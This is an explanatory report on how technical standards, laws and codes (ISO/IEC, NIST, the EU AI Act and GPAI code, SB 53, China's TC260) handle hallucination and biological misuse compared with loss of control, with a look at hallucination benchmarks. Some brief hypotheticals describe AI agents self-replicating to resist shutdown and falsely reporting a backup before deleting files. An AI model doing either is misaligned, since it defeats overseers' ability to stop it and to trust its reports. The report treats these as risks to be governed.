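# Technical Standards for AI Risks Beyond Loss of Control: Hallucination and Biological Misuse

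## What technical standards do, and how the three risks differ

A technical standard is a published document of agreed definitions, test methods or requirements that others can apply and check. Standards fix the dimensions of shipping containers and the way a factory documents its quality checks. Since the late 2010s, the organisations that write them, known as standards bodies, have also been working on artificial intelligence. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which write AI standards jointly, are formal international bodies whose members are national standards bodies. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a US government agency. Others are private associations of engineers or companies. Standards are voluntary unless something else, usually a law or a contract, makes them binding.

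Much recent work on standards for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) is about loss of control, where AI systems act outside human direction in ways that people cannot readily correct. Two other risks pose different problems for standards writers. One is hallucination, where language models sometimes state falsehoods as fluently as facts. The other is that people could use models to help make biological weapons.

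### Five kinds of standard

*Standards for AI Governance* (Cihon, 2019) separates product specifications, which concern the AI system itself, from process specifications, which concern how people research, build and deploy it. A finer division, based on what each standard contains, is more useful for comparing risks.

A terminology standard defines what words mean. ISO/IEC 22989, published in 2022, does this for the basic vocabulary of AI. Without a shared definition, two laboratories that both report a "hallucination rate" may be counting different things, which would make their numbers impossible to compare.

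A test method specifies how a laboratory should measure something, but may leave open what result is good enough. For example, ITU-T F.781.2 sets out test protocols for AI-based medical software and the evidence a maker needs, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications. Test methods are hard to write for AI because independent laboratories should be able to follow them and get consistent results, yet the same model given the same input can produce different outputs from one run to the next. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) describes this problem and proposes requiring stable measurements instead of identical outputs. A laboratory would fix the software version and random seeds for a baseline, vary the conditions in a controlled way, and report how much the measured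 property changes.

A performance limit is a pass mark. Bisconti and Galisai give the example of a standard for AI tools that help sort patients by urgency. It would require a minimum sensitivity (the share of ill patients the tool flags) and a minimum specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). They argue that a general AI standard cannot contain such numbers, because a miss rate that is fine in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. They therefore want general standards to supply the methods and sector standards to supply the limits.

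A management process standard, such as ISO/IEC 42001, governs the organisation. The ITU describes ISO/IEC 42001 as requiring an organisation to establish roles, risk processes and cycles of improvement for each stage of AI development. A company can meet these requirements and still release a model that makes many mistakes, although it should have a procedure for detecting them.

Conformity assessment is checking, by the maker or an outsider, that a product or organisation meets a standard. It is worth little if the checker is incompetent, so some standards set rules for assessors. ISO/IEC 42006, for example, sets competence requirements for auditors of AI management systems.

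Real documents often mix these kinds. They also mix requirements, introduced by "shall", with recommendations, introduced by "should". A firm can conform to a standard without following any of its recommendations.

### From proposal to publication

The procedure at ISO and IEC is slow by design, because its purpose is agreement among countries. Under the ISO/IEC directives (2026), a new project starts with a proposal, typically from a national standards body. The countries that participate in the relevant committee then vote, by default over 12 weeks. To pass, the proposal needs the support of two-thirds of those voting, and four or five countries, depending on the committee's size, must commit experts to the work. A "no" vote without a written justification does not count.

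The experts write a working draft, for which the directives set no fixed period. According to ISO, they act as individuals in this group, not as national delegates. Once they agree, the draft goes to the whole committee for eight to 16 weeks of comments, and the committee must respond to every comment. Further drafts follow until the chair judges that there is consensus, which the directives define as general agreement with an "absence of sustained opposition to substantial issues" from any important part of the interests concerned. Objectors have a right to be heard, but they have no veto because consensus does not require unanimity.

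In the enquiry stage, which comes next, all the national bodies vote over 12 weeks. The draft passes if two-thirds of the votes from the committee's participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If it passes and needs no technical changes, it can go straight to publication. Otherwise there is usually a final draft, followed by a two-month yes-or-no vote with the same thresholds.

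Developing a standard often takes 18 to 36 months, according to the ITU report. The default voting and comment periods add up to about 40 weeks, and drafting and handling comments take up the rest. Under the directives, ISO and IEC automatically cancel a project that has not reached the approval stage within 36 months, subject to one extension of up to a year. Time that laboratories spend trying out a test on each other's equipment does not count towards the limit. This exemption could matter a good deal for AI test methods, which need such trials. A committee that cannot settle the technical issues in time may instead publish a Technical Specification, a lesser document that serves until there is agreement on a full standard.

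European standards follow a similar sequence, but it can begin with a request from the European Commission. Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, do most of the standards drafting for the EU's AI Act through a joint committee. Hennessy and Mügge, in *European standardization in flux*, describe this as the EU delegating detailed rulemaking to private bodies while trying to keep some control over the result. An annex to each standard matches its clauses to provisions of the law, and independent consultants appointed by the Commission check the matches.

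The first standard to come out of this process, EN 18286 on quality management, took 41 months from request to legal effect. The Commission made its request in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025). The draft went out for enquiry on 30 October 2025, according to the catalogue entry for CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286*. The formal vote closed on 11 June 2026. CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July, and it became applicable under the Act on 14 October, after the Commission published its decision in the EU's Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The draft of the companion standard on risk management, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026),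 went to national members for enquiry only in May 2026.

### How a voluntary document gains force

EU law gives technical standards legal effect mainly through the presumption of conformity. Under Article 40 of the AI Act, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, a high-risk AI system or a general-purpose model that conforms to a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. A harmonised standard is a European standard that the Commission has cited in the Official Journal. "High-risk" is the Act's category for uses such as safety components of regulated products.

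Under this presumption, a provider that follows a cited standard can point to the standard, while one that follows its own method has to defend that method piece by piece. Bisconti and Galisai stress that the provider must still comply with the law. Using the standard is optional, but it is the cheaper way to show compliance, which is reason enough for most companies.

As of October 2026, this mechanism could rely on only one harmonised standard under the Act, EN 18286, according to the Parliamentary Research Service. That standard supports Article 17, on quality management, as BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026) explains, so it concerns the organisation and sets no limit on a model's errors. The rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the standards were late. They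 will now apply from 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in products, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*.

The gap is wider for general-purpose models, where hallucination and biological misuse mostly arise. As of October 2026, the Commission had not even requested standards for them. It points developers to a code of practice, which it presents as a comparable tool, but only a harmonised standard can give the presumption of conformity. The procedure may also change, because the Commission has proposed replacing Regulation 1025/2012, the European standardisation law to which Article 40 refers (Adach, 2026, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*).

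California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, works differently. It applies most heavily to "large frontier developers", which Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025) defines as companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenues above $500 million. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires each of them to publish a "frontier AI framework" describing, among other things, how it approaches incorporating national standards, international standards and industry-consensus best practices.

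California's AI safety law requires a developer to describe its approach to standards, and a California Assembly committee analysis noted that the bill prescribed no particular standards for the disclosures. A developer that wrote two vague sentences about standards might well satisfy the law. Some summaries overstate the requirement. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, for example, the frameworks must show alignment with national and international standards.

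But a developer is bound by any specific commitments it writes into its framework. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2025) sets penalties of up to $1 million per violation for developers that fail to comply with their own frameworks. So if a company's framework says it will follow ISO/IEC 42001, a voluntary standard, the state can enforce that commitment. This creates a slightly perverse incentive, since the vaguest framework is the safest to publish. For a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, the maximum penalty per violation is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue.

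Procurement, insurance and liability can give a standard force even when no statute names it. Cihon lists government purchasing requirements among the ways standards spread. If a health ministry buys only certified software, for example, any company that wants to sell to it must get certified. An insurer can require the same certificate for cover, or charge more without it. In a negligence case, a court may look at published standards when it decides what a careful developer would have done, though following a standard is rarely a complete defence. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software as a product and gave member states until 9 December 2026 to write the new rules into national law.

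These pressures are stronger for some risks than for others. Cihon argued that market forces are too weak to spread standards for fundamental research and other practices far removed from any sale. A customer who gets wrong answers can complain or switch suppliers, but most victims of a biological attack would never have bought anything from the developer.

### Hallucination, biological misuse and loss of control

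A hallucination, which NIST calls confabulation, is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. The lawyers had asked an ordinary question and did not check the answer, and nobody involved wanted false citations.

Biological misuse is the deliberate use of AI to help make, obtain or release a harmful biological agent. For example, a person who wants to start an outbreak but lacks the training might ask a chatbot for advice that would otherwise have to come from an experienced scientist. The key measure is uplift, meaning how much more the person achieves with the model than with other available tools, such as a search engine and textbooks. If the model only repeats what a library offers, the uplift is close to zero, even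 if the conversation looks alarming.

Loss of control occurs when an AI system departs from what people have directed it to do and they cannot readily stop or correct it. This can happen without any user intending it. For example, an AI agent that manages a company's servers might copy itself to outside machines and keep running after staff try to shut it down.

SB 53's definition of "catastrophic risk" covers biological misuse and loss of control, but not ordinary hallucination. Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California’s AI Safety Law* summarises the definition as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, through a model that enables weapons creation, commits serious crimes or escapes its developer's control. Ordinary hallucination falls outside it even if the harm across millions of users adds up to a large total.

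| | Hallucination | Biological misuse | Loss of control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does it need an ill-intentioned person? | No | Yes | No, though someone could bring it about on purpose |
| How often does harm occur? | Often, in everyday use | Attempts are rare and successes would be rarer | No catastrophe so far; smaller failures turn up in tests and in use |
| How severe can it be? | Usually minor, sometimes grave for the person affected, as in medicine | Mass death | Very severe, and possibly irreversible |
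| Can testers publish the tests? | Mostly, but models may then train on the questions | The design and overall results, but not sensitive questions or answers | Partly; a model that has seen a test may recognise it |
| Where can a safeguard act? | In training, in the sources a model consults, and when a person checks the answer | In training, in access to the model, in monitoring of its use, and at suppliers of synthetic DNA | In training, in the permissions an agent has, in monitoring, and in the means of shutting it down |

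The differences in the table are matters of degree, and some cases fit more than one column. But the differences are large enough to affect what a standards body can usefully write.

A performance limit can work for hallucinations because they are frequent. A tester can put many questions to a model, count the false answers and report a rate with its margin of error. A buyer or regulator can then set a maximum rate, provided that it comes from the field of use, as Bisconti and Galisai argue. Biological misuse has no comparable rate to limit, because nobody can collect a sample of attacks, and a low frequency would not be reassuring if one success could kill thousands of people. Testers instead have to measure what a model would enable someone to do, and then judge how much is too much. The limit can still be a number, but it marks a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a developer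 or a rule requires stronger safeguards.

The risks also differ in how much of a test can safely be published. A standard works because strangers can read it and repeat the check. For hallucination, the main drawback of publishing test questions is that they become less useful and testers need new ones. A detailed biological test, published with its answers, could help an attacker. A public standard can describe how to design such a test, how to store it securely and what qualifications the testers need, while a few trusted people keep the questions. Such a standard relies less on test methods and more on management processes and rules for assessors. Outsiders cannot rerun the test, so they must rely on whoever did. Cihon made a related point about openness between laboratories, that a credible public commitment to a specific standard gives others partial information about a laboratory's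 practices without full disclosure. For biological tests, partial information may be the most that can safely be made public.

Like biological misuse, loss of control is rare and severe, and some of the same process standards could serve both. Safeguards against loss of control constrain the AI system and the organisation running it, but those against biological misuse can also constrain the user, and some apply outside the AI industry. For example, a company that sells synthetic DNA can check its orders and customers without knowing whether a model was involved, so a standard for DNA suppliers may reduce an AI risk even if it doesn't mention AI.

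The two risks also conflict in a way that no single accuracy score can settle. A model that makes fewer mistakes about biology is more useful to a student, and it may be more useful to an attacker for the same reason. The improvement would correctly count as progress under a hallucination standard, but it might also correctly count as a reason for stronger safeguards in an evaluation for biological misuse.

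## What existing standards and codes say about each risk

Of the documents that cover both hallucination and biological misuse, a voluntary American guide is the most detailed. European rules cover the two risks in separate instruments, and the main international standards name neither.

### NIST's profile for generative AI

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (AI 600-1, 2024) adapts the agency's general framework for AI risk to generative models. It describes 12 risks and suggests actions for them. The first two, in alphabetical order, are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) information and confabulation.

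NIST's definition of confabulation covers false statements about the world, as well as answers that stray from the user's prompt or contradict something the model wrote earlier in the same context. NIST treats these errors as a natural result of how language models work, since they predict likely words and a likely sentence can be false. In a footnote, NIST notes that some commenters objected to the term "hallucination" because it attributes human characteristics to software. The same objection could also apply to "confabulation", which is a term from psychiatry.

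The CBRN entry covers easier access to dangerous information and to design capabilities. When the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024) commented on the draft in June 2024, the category was called "CBRN Information". The final version added "or Capabilities", which fits biological AI tools, since these are trained on scientific data and could help with design. For chatbots, the entry cites studies in which model outputs gave minimal help beyond a search engine, and it notes that making a weapon still takes expertise, materials and infrastructure. Those studies tested models from around 2023, so the passage is not a reliable description of current ones.

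NIST marks each suggested action with the risks it addresses. It marks 31 actions for CBRN and 18 for confabulation, with four marked for both. These actions fall under the framework's four functions as follows.

| Function | CBRN actions | Confabulation actions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Govern (set policies and responsibilities) | 13 | 3 |
| Map (work out the context and what could go wrong) | 4 | 0 |
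| Measure (test and track) | 9 | 10 |
| Manage (decide and respond) | 5 | 5 |

The largest group of CBRN actions covers who makes decisions and when. A developer should write a test plan before it builds a highly capable model, involve national security professionals where the system may raise such risks, protect whistleblowers, and have a plan to halt development or deployment if the risk becomes unacceptable. It should also review training data for CBRN information and remove that information where appropriate.

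More than half of the confabulation actions are about measurement. Developers should check the sources and citations in a model's outputs before and after release. They should also test the system in realistic conditions, avoid drawing conclusions from anecdotes, and keep a record of errors and near misses.

The marks are a rough guide. NIST lists fact-checking and comparing outputs with known correct answers under "information integrity", so the figure of 18 understates what the profile offers on hallucination.

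One of the four shared actions is for organisations to set minimum performance thresholds and use them in release decisions. Another is to retrain or retire models that fall outside defined limits. NIST gives no numbers for either risk, so a company can follow the advice with any threshold it chooses.

One further action is for organisations to evaluate new ways of measuring CBRN and other risks while keeping the model's outputs factually accurate. It includes no guidance on whether accuracy or safety should come first when the two conflict.

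Loss of control is not among the 12 risks in NIST's profile. NIST limited the profile to risks for which there was evidence in 2024 and left out speculative ones that more advanced systems might pose. Some of the suggested actions would still help with loss of control, such as having protocols for switching a system off, but NIST links those protocols to information security and the supply chain.

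President Trump revoked the executive order behind the profile in January 2025, but in June 2026 NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page still listed the July 2024 version. NIST is revising the parent framework. According to a notice on NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), the White House told the agency in its July 2025 AI Action Plan to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change. A March update (NIST, 2026) lists this revision among the agency's tasks under the plan. If NIST made the same edit to the profile, it would affect a passage that describes confabulation as a source of misinformation, but the confabulation entry itself does not use the word and could remain unchanged.

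NIST's newer work mostly addresses one risk at a time. Its draft guidelines on misuse, AI 800-1, cover biological misuse at greater length, and NIST sought comments on a draft about measuring uplift in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term US agencies now use for AI.) In October 2026, NIST and two security agencies released the closest thing to guidance on loss of control, ten voluntary practices for handling incidents while developers train and evaluate AI agents, as gHale reported in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (2026). They target agents that work on long tasks with little supervision, especially before release or with reduced safeguards.

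An exception is a report on incident management, which NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced in November. The report covers harms from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions together, and those correspond fairly well to biological misuse, hallucination and loss of control. But it only summarizes workshop participants' views and areas for future work, and contains no requirements.

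### ISO/IEC 42001 and 23894

ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard, and ISO/IEC 23894, the guidance on AI risk management, both date from 2023 and name none of the three risks. They describe how an organisation should find and handle its risks, but the organisation decides what those risks are.

ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to assess its AI risks, choose controls to treat them, and compare those controls with a list in an annex. The organisation must then write a "statement of applicability" giving its reasons for including or leaving out each control. It must also assess how its systems could affect individuals and society. A hospital supplier that follows these steps properly will almost certainly identify hallucination as a risk, because wrong answers are the obvious way its product could hurt someone. The same steps might lead a frontier developer to identify biological misuse,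 but the developer might miss it if nobody doing the assessment knows any biology.

An auditor can check that the company carried out the assessment and acted on it, but has no agreed list of frontier risks to compare the assessment with. Two certified companies may therefore have looked at quite different dangers. This limitation comes from making the standard general enough for both a bank and a chatbot developer to use.

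ISO/IEC 23894 adapts ISO 31000, the general standard on risk management, to AI. It is guidance, so it contains only recommendations and companies cannot be certified against it. An annex lists common sources of AI risk, including the level of automation. This is the closest either document comes to addressing loss of control, but it applies equally to systems that nobody expects to resist being turned off, such as factory robots.

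UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity has tried to fill the gaps in these general documents. Its risk-management profile for general-purpose models, published in 2023 and updated in January 2025, builds on the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 23894. Under the profile, developers should define unacceptable risk in advance and use that definition to decide whether to build or release a model. It covers both models that help with weapons and models that evade human control. The profile is voluntary, but it shows that the general standards can be extended to cover the risks of frontier AI.

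### The EU's code for general-purpose models

The safety and security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI), published in 2025, names four "systemic" risks that providers of the most capable models must always assess. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists them as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation, so hallucination is not among them.

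A provider that signs the Code commits to writing a safety framework, putting it into practice and keeping it up to date, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. For each systemic risk, the provider analyses how likely and how severe the harm would be, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If it is not, the provider adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. To judge whether a risk is acceptable, the provider sets its own capability thresholds, which are tiers of risk defined by what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the current model's capabilities.

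The Code's entry on CBRN risk covers models that make it easier for malicious people to carry out attacks or that make attacks more damaging. It also covers accidents, so it is broader than biological misuse. The entry on loss of control covers people losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model, and lists deception and self-replication as possible causes.

An appendix to the Code lists a tendency to hallucinate among the "propensities" that a provider should consider as possible sources of systemic risk, so the Code treats hallucination as something that might contribute to a larger danger. CSET notes that the Code also expects providers to look for other systemic risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights. A provider that found its model giving false medical advice across Europe could therefore, and perhaps should, identify that as an additional risk, though the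 provider makes the first judgement on whether to do so.

There are defensible reasons for this arrangement. The AI Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models, but weaker models also hallucinate, often more. The chapter also covers models, not the products built on them, but the rate of false answers depends partly on the product, such as whether it retrieves documents before answering. These reasons make the Code an awkward place to address the harm from hallucination, though they don't make that harm any smaller.

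The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, found that safety benchmarks for the four named risks were still in development. It recommended reserving the more rigorous and costly evaluations for models that first meet a simpler criterion.

The Code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it in July 2025. The duties behind it are legally binding, and enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's timeline. A provider that has not signed the Code must show another way that it has assessed and reduced systemic risk. The Act does not impose a general duty on providers to keep a model's error rate below a set level.

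### Accuracy under the AI Act

Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems, and only those, to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their life. Providers must state the accuracy level and metrics in the instructions for use. The article contains no figures and leaves the Commission to encourage work on benchmarks and measurement methods.

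Whether Article 15 covers a false answer therefore depends on the use for which the provider sold the system. The Act classes emergency triage systems as high-risk, so the provider of one that uses a language model would have to declare its level of accuracy. If a parent asks a general chatbot about a child's symptoms, Article 15 does not apply, even if the chatbot uses the same model and gives the same wrong answer.

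Article 15 does not address biological weapons. Article 14 partly addresses loss of control by requiring that people can oversee a high-risk system and interrupt it, for instance with a stop button. The drafters had products such as medical devices and recruitment software in mind, and a stop button helps less with a system that can copy itself elsewhere.

In a 2024 paper, the Joint Research Centre said the role of standards is to define how providers can meet such requirements in practice. The standards for accuracy are unfinished. JTC 21, the joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, has published 18 documents and has 35 in development, according to Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site. CEN and CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the first part of a series numbered prEN 18229, went to enquiry in May 2026, the same month as the risk-management draft. This first part covers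 only logging, the automatic records a system keeps.

Accuracy now seems to have its own part in the series, as StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* entry lists it as Part 4. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) entry for Part 2 in the German catalogue still has "Accuracy and robustness" in its title, but its abstract is about transparency. The committee probably split the series, and the title is left over from the old plan.

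According to its abstract, Part 4 will provide terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance on accuracy for every sector. It is therefore unlikely to set a maximum hallucination rate, for the reason Bisconti and Galisai gave. It could usefully require providers to report false answers separately from refusals, or to state which subjects they tested. More specific test methods for language models are being prepared in ISO/IEC 42119-8 and NIST AI 800-2.

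Providers may have no time to prepare using the finished accuracy part before the first high-risk rules apply. EN 18286, the quality-management standard, took eleven and a half months from the start of its enquiry to legal effect. DIN dates its edition of the Part 2 draft January 2027. If the accuracy part kept to a similar schedule and moved at the same pace, it would take effect in December 2027, just as those rules begin to apply.

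In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) described an exceptional measure to speed up AI standards by letting them skip the formal vote after a positive enquiry. Comments from the enquiry are then held over for the next version. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (ETUC, 2025) reported a new calendar with strict time limits for resolving comments. EN 18286 still went to a formal vote. If the accuracy standard skips the formal vote, a hallucination test requested during the enquiry may not appear until the second edition, after companies have built their procedures around the first.

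Outsiders also find it hard to follow the committee's work before the enquiry opens. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), dated 27 November, suggests that this complaint has reached EU institutions.

### China's safety framework

China's framework covers all three risks in one document. National Technical Committee 260 (TC260), the standards committee for cybersecurity, released version 1.0 in September 2024 and version 2.0 a year later. The framework is a policy document that guides later standards and sets no pass marks.

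SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024), whose English text TC260 supplied, puts hallucination under "unreliable output" and defines it much as NIST does. It lists this among the technology's inherent risks, along with bias and weak robustness. Its application risks include AI lowering the skill a non-expert needs to obtain or use biological weapons, and AI escaping human control in the future.

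Version 2.0 goes further on catastrophic risks. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) points to the framework's warning about "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. The phrase, which can confuse English readers, refers to weapons knowledge spreading to people who should not have it, so the passage is about misuse. According to China Daily, the framework explains that broad training datasets may contain foundational knowledge about such weapons. The framework also mentions biology under research ethics, because AI makes biological information more widely accessible.

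Version 2.0 treats loss of control over the AI itself separately. A new addendum of principles for trustworthy AI calls for ultimate human control, according to China Daily, which quotes the law professor Hong Yanqing on the need to guard against "runaway risks" that could threaten human survival. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* explains that the framework now also gives technical advice for each stage of a system's development and use. The framework includes hallucination and weapons among the risks developers should worry about, but it provides no test for judging how serious either risk is.

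### New projects

The first formal American standards project on frontier risks began in 2026. ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) invited participants in June to work on INCITS 594202x, a "Framework for Managing Unique Risks from Frontier AI". ANSI, the American National Standards Institute, accredits US standards developers, including INCITS, which develops information technology standards. The "202x" is a placeholder until the publication year is known.

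The announcement gives advanced cybersecurity and biological threats as examples of "distinct risks to public safety and security". It names neither hallucination nor loss of control, although the chair of the INCITS AI committee, Rohit Israni, refers to "increasingly autonomous and capable systems". Errors of fact are common to all language models, so there is good reason to leave them out of a standard limited to the "unique" risks of frontier AI. Whether the standard covers loss of control will depend on who takes part in drafting it. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large developers, has been prominent so far. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, is quoted in the announcement and was due to chair a session on the project in July with experts from Microsoft, NIST and the Berkeley centre.

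ISO and IEC have begun preliminary work on the safety of AI models. Committees use preliminary items for subjects that are not yet mature enough for a formal proposal, so the countries involved have not voted on a scope. If the item becomes a project, its scope will matter more than usual, because "safety" could mean that a model's answers do not injure its users, that the model does not help with an attack, or that people can keep it under control.

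### Accuracy, public safety and the cases between

These documents generally treat hallucination as a problem of accuracy and quality, and biological misuse and loss of control as threats to public safety. NIST's profile links each risk to the qualities of trustworthy AI it threatens, and it links validity and reliability to confabulation but not to CBRN risk. A footnote suggests a similar grouping, with confabulation among technical malfunctions and CBRN under misuse. The EU covers accuracy in Article 15 and catastrophic risks in the Code. Version 1.0 of the Chinese framework separates inherent flaws from dangerous applications.

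But this distinction is less firm than it sounds. NIST also lists "safe" among the qualities that confabulation threatens, and gives the example of a false summary of a patient's records that leads a doctor to the wrong treatment. Article 15 is part of a product safety law, where accuracy matters because inaccurate systems can hurt people. The rules on hallucination can fairly be called quality rules, but that label understates how serious the consequences can be.

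The clearest gap is serious harm from a general chatbot's wrong answers. Article 15 does not apply because the provider did not sell the chatbot for a high-risk use, and the Code is hard to apply because the harm is not specific to advanced capabilities. ISO/IEC 42001 would cover the harm if the company chose to look for it. People ask chatbots about their health every day, so this is probably the largest source of harm for which the documents set no specific requirement.

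Suppose an AI agent reports that it has backed up a company's files when it has not, and then deletes the originals. The report is a hallucination by any definition, but the damage comes from the deletion, which nobody could reverse in time. Under an accuracy standard, this would count as one false statement. A standard on loss of control might not cover the case, because the agent was trying to follow instructions. In a 2026 keynote at ANSI's summit, Schlenoff noted that no consensus standards yet existed for agents. AIUC-1, a private standard for agents, does include tests for hallucination.

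A model could also contribute to biological harm without an attacker, by giving a legitimate researcher wrong advice about laboratory safety that leads to an accident. The Code's reference to CBRN accidents might cover this, but a test for whether a model helps malicious users would probably miss it, because such tests score correct answers as dangerous. Standards for screening DNA orders would not help either, since the customer is legitimate.

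| Document | Status | Hallucination | Biological misuse | Loss of control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NIST AI 600-1 | Voluntary guide, July 2024 | Named, as confabulation | Named, within CBRN | Not named |
| ISO/IEC 42001 and 23894 | Voluntary standards, 2023 | Only if the organisation identifies it | Only if the organisation identifies it | Only if the organisation identifies it |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary way to meet legal duties, July 2025 | Listed as a tendency that may contribute to other risks | Named, within CBRN | Named |
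| AI Act, Article 15 | Law, applying from December 2027 to high-risk systems | Covered as accuracy | Not covered | Not covered; Article 14 requires human oversight |
| prEN 18229, accuracy part | In development | Accuracy in general | Outside its subject | Outside its subject |
| TC260 framework | Policy framework, 2024 and 2025 | Named in version 1.0, as unreliable output | Named | Named |
| INCITS 594202x | In development since 2026 | Absent from the announcement | Named in the announcement | Not named in the announcement |

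## How hallucination is measured

None of the main standards and codes sets a numerical limit on false answers, and any such limit would have to be based on a test. Many tests exist, but the same model can do well on one and badly on another, largely because the tests count different errors.

### False statements and unsupported statements

Some hallucinations are false claims about the world, while others are claims that aren't supported by a document the user gave the model. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), which describes a set of tests from Google, treats these as separate problems.

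Suppose a company's annual report gives the wrong founding year, and a user asks a model to summarise the report. A summary that repeats the year is faithful to the report but false, while one that silently corrects it is true but unsupported by the report. Which counts as an error depends on what the summary is for. A lawyer summarising a witness statement needs to keep the witness's mistakes, but a student writing about the company needs the right year.

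Researchers also use the terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic", which divide the errors slightly differently. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) defines an intrinsic hallucination as one that contradicts the user's prompt, and an extrinsic hallucination as one that contradicts the training data or the outside world. If a model summarizing a document adds a true detail that the document doesn't support, the detail fits neither definition, but a test of faithfulness to the document would count it as an error.

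Theorists sometimes use a stranger definition. *Innovation* (2026) describes an earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala in which a "fact" is anything that belongs to the distribution of documents behind the training data. Under this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, even if the statement is true. The definition is convenient for proving theorems but would be a poor basis for a product test.

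A model can be good at answering from memory but bad at staying within a supplied document, or the reverse. In December 2025, Cheng and colleagues reported that OpenAI's o3 scored 57.1 per cent on questions answered from memory and 36.2 per cent on staying within a document, while Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus scored 30.6 per cent on the memory test and 62.1 per cent on the document test. A law firm choosing between the two to summarise case files would have picked the wrong one if it had looked only at the memory scores. Newer models have since replaced both.

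### Short questions answered from memory

The simplest design uses questions with one short, checkable answer. OpenAI's SimpleQA, released in late 2024, has 4,326 of them. The tester sends each question to the model without documents or web search. A second model compares the reply with an answer key and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. Short replies make the marking easy and fairly reliable. However, *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) acknowledges that nobody knows whether a model that improves on short answers also improves on long ones.

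AA-Omniscience, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, applies the same design to professional knowledge. The original version (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*) had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. An agent running on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and revised or removed the ambiguous ones. The company also tried each question on models from many laboratories to make sure the final set was hard enough.

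In the test itself, the model gets no tools, and its instructions say that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. A judge model then sorts the replies into correct, partially correct, incorrect and not attempted. Two of the resulting measures matter most here:

- Net score = 100 × (correct − incorrect) ÷ all questions
- Hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (all questions − correct)

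The hallucination rate is the share of the model's misses that are false answers rather than partial answers or abstentions (replies in which the model declines to answer or says it does not know). It is not the share of all its answers that are false, though the name is easy to misread that way.

Artificial Analysis launched version 1.1 in October 2026 with 3,000 questions, after removing those that had become too easy. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79 per cent, according to *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The table compares it with Claude 4.1 Opus, which led when the benchmark first appeared. The figures marked "about" are calculated from the accuracy and the net score.

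| | Claude 4.1 Opus, November 2025 | Claude Fable 5.2, late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Question set | Original, 6,000 questions | Version 1.1, 3,000 questions |
| Correct | 36% | 79% |
| Incorrect | about 31% | about 12% |
| Net score | 4.8 | 67 |
| Hallucination rate | about 49% | about 57% |

Scores have risen quickly. Only three models scored above zero at the launch in 2025. During 2026, the top net score on the old questions rose to 33 (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) and later to 44 (GPT-6 Astra). But the leader's gain seems to come mostly from having the right answer more often. When Fable 5.2 lacks the right answer, it still gives a false one more than half the time. That rate is no better than the leader's a year earlier, although the newer questions are harder.

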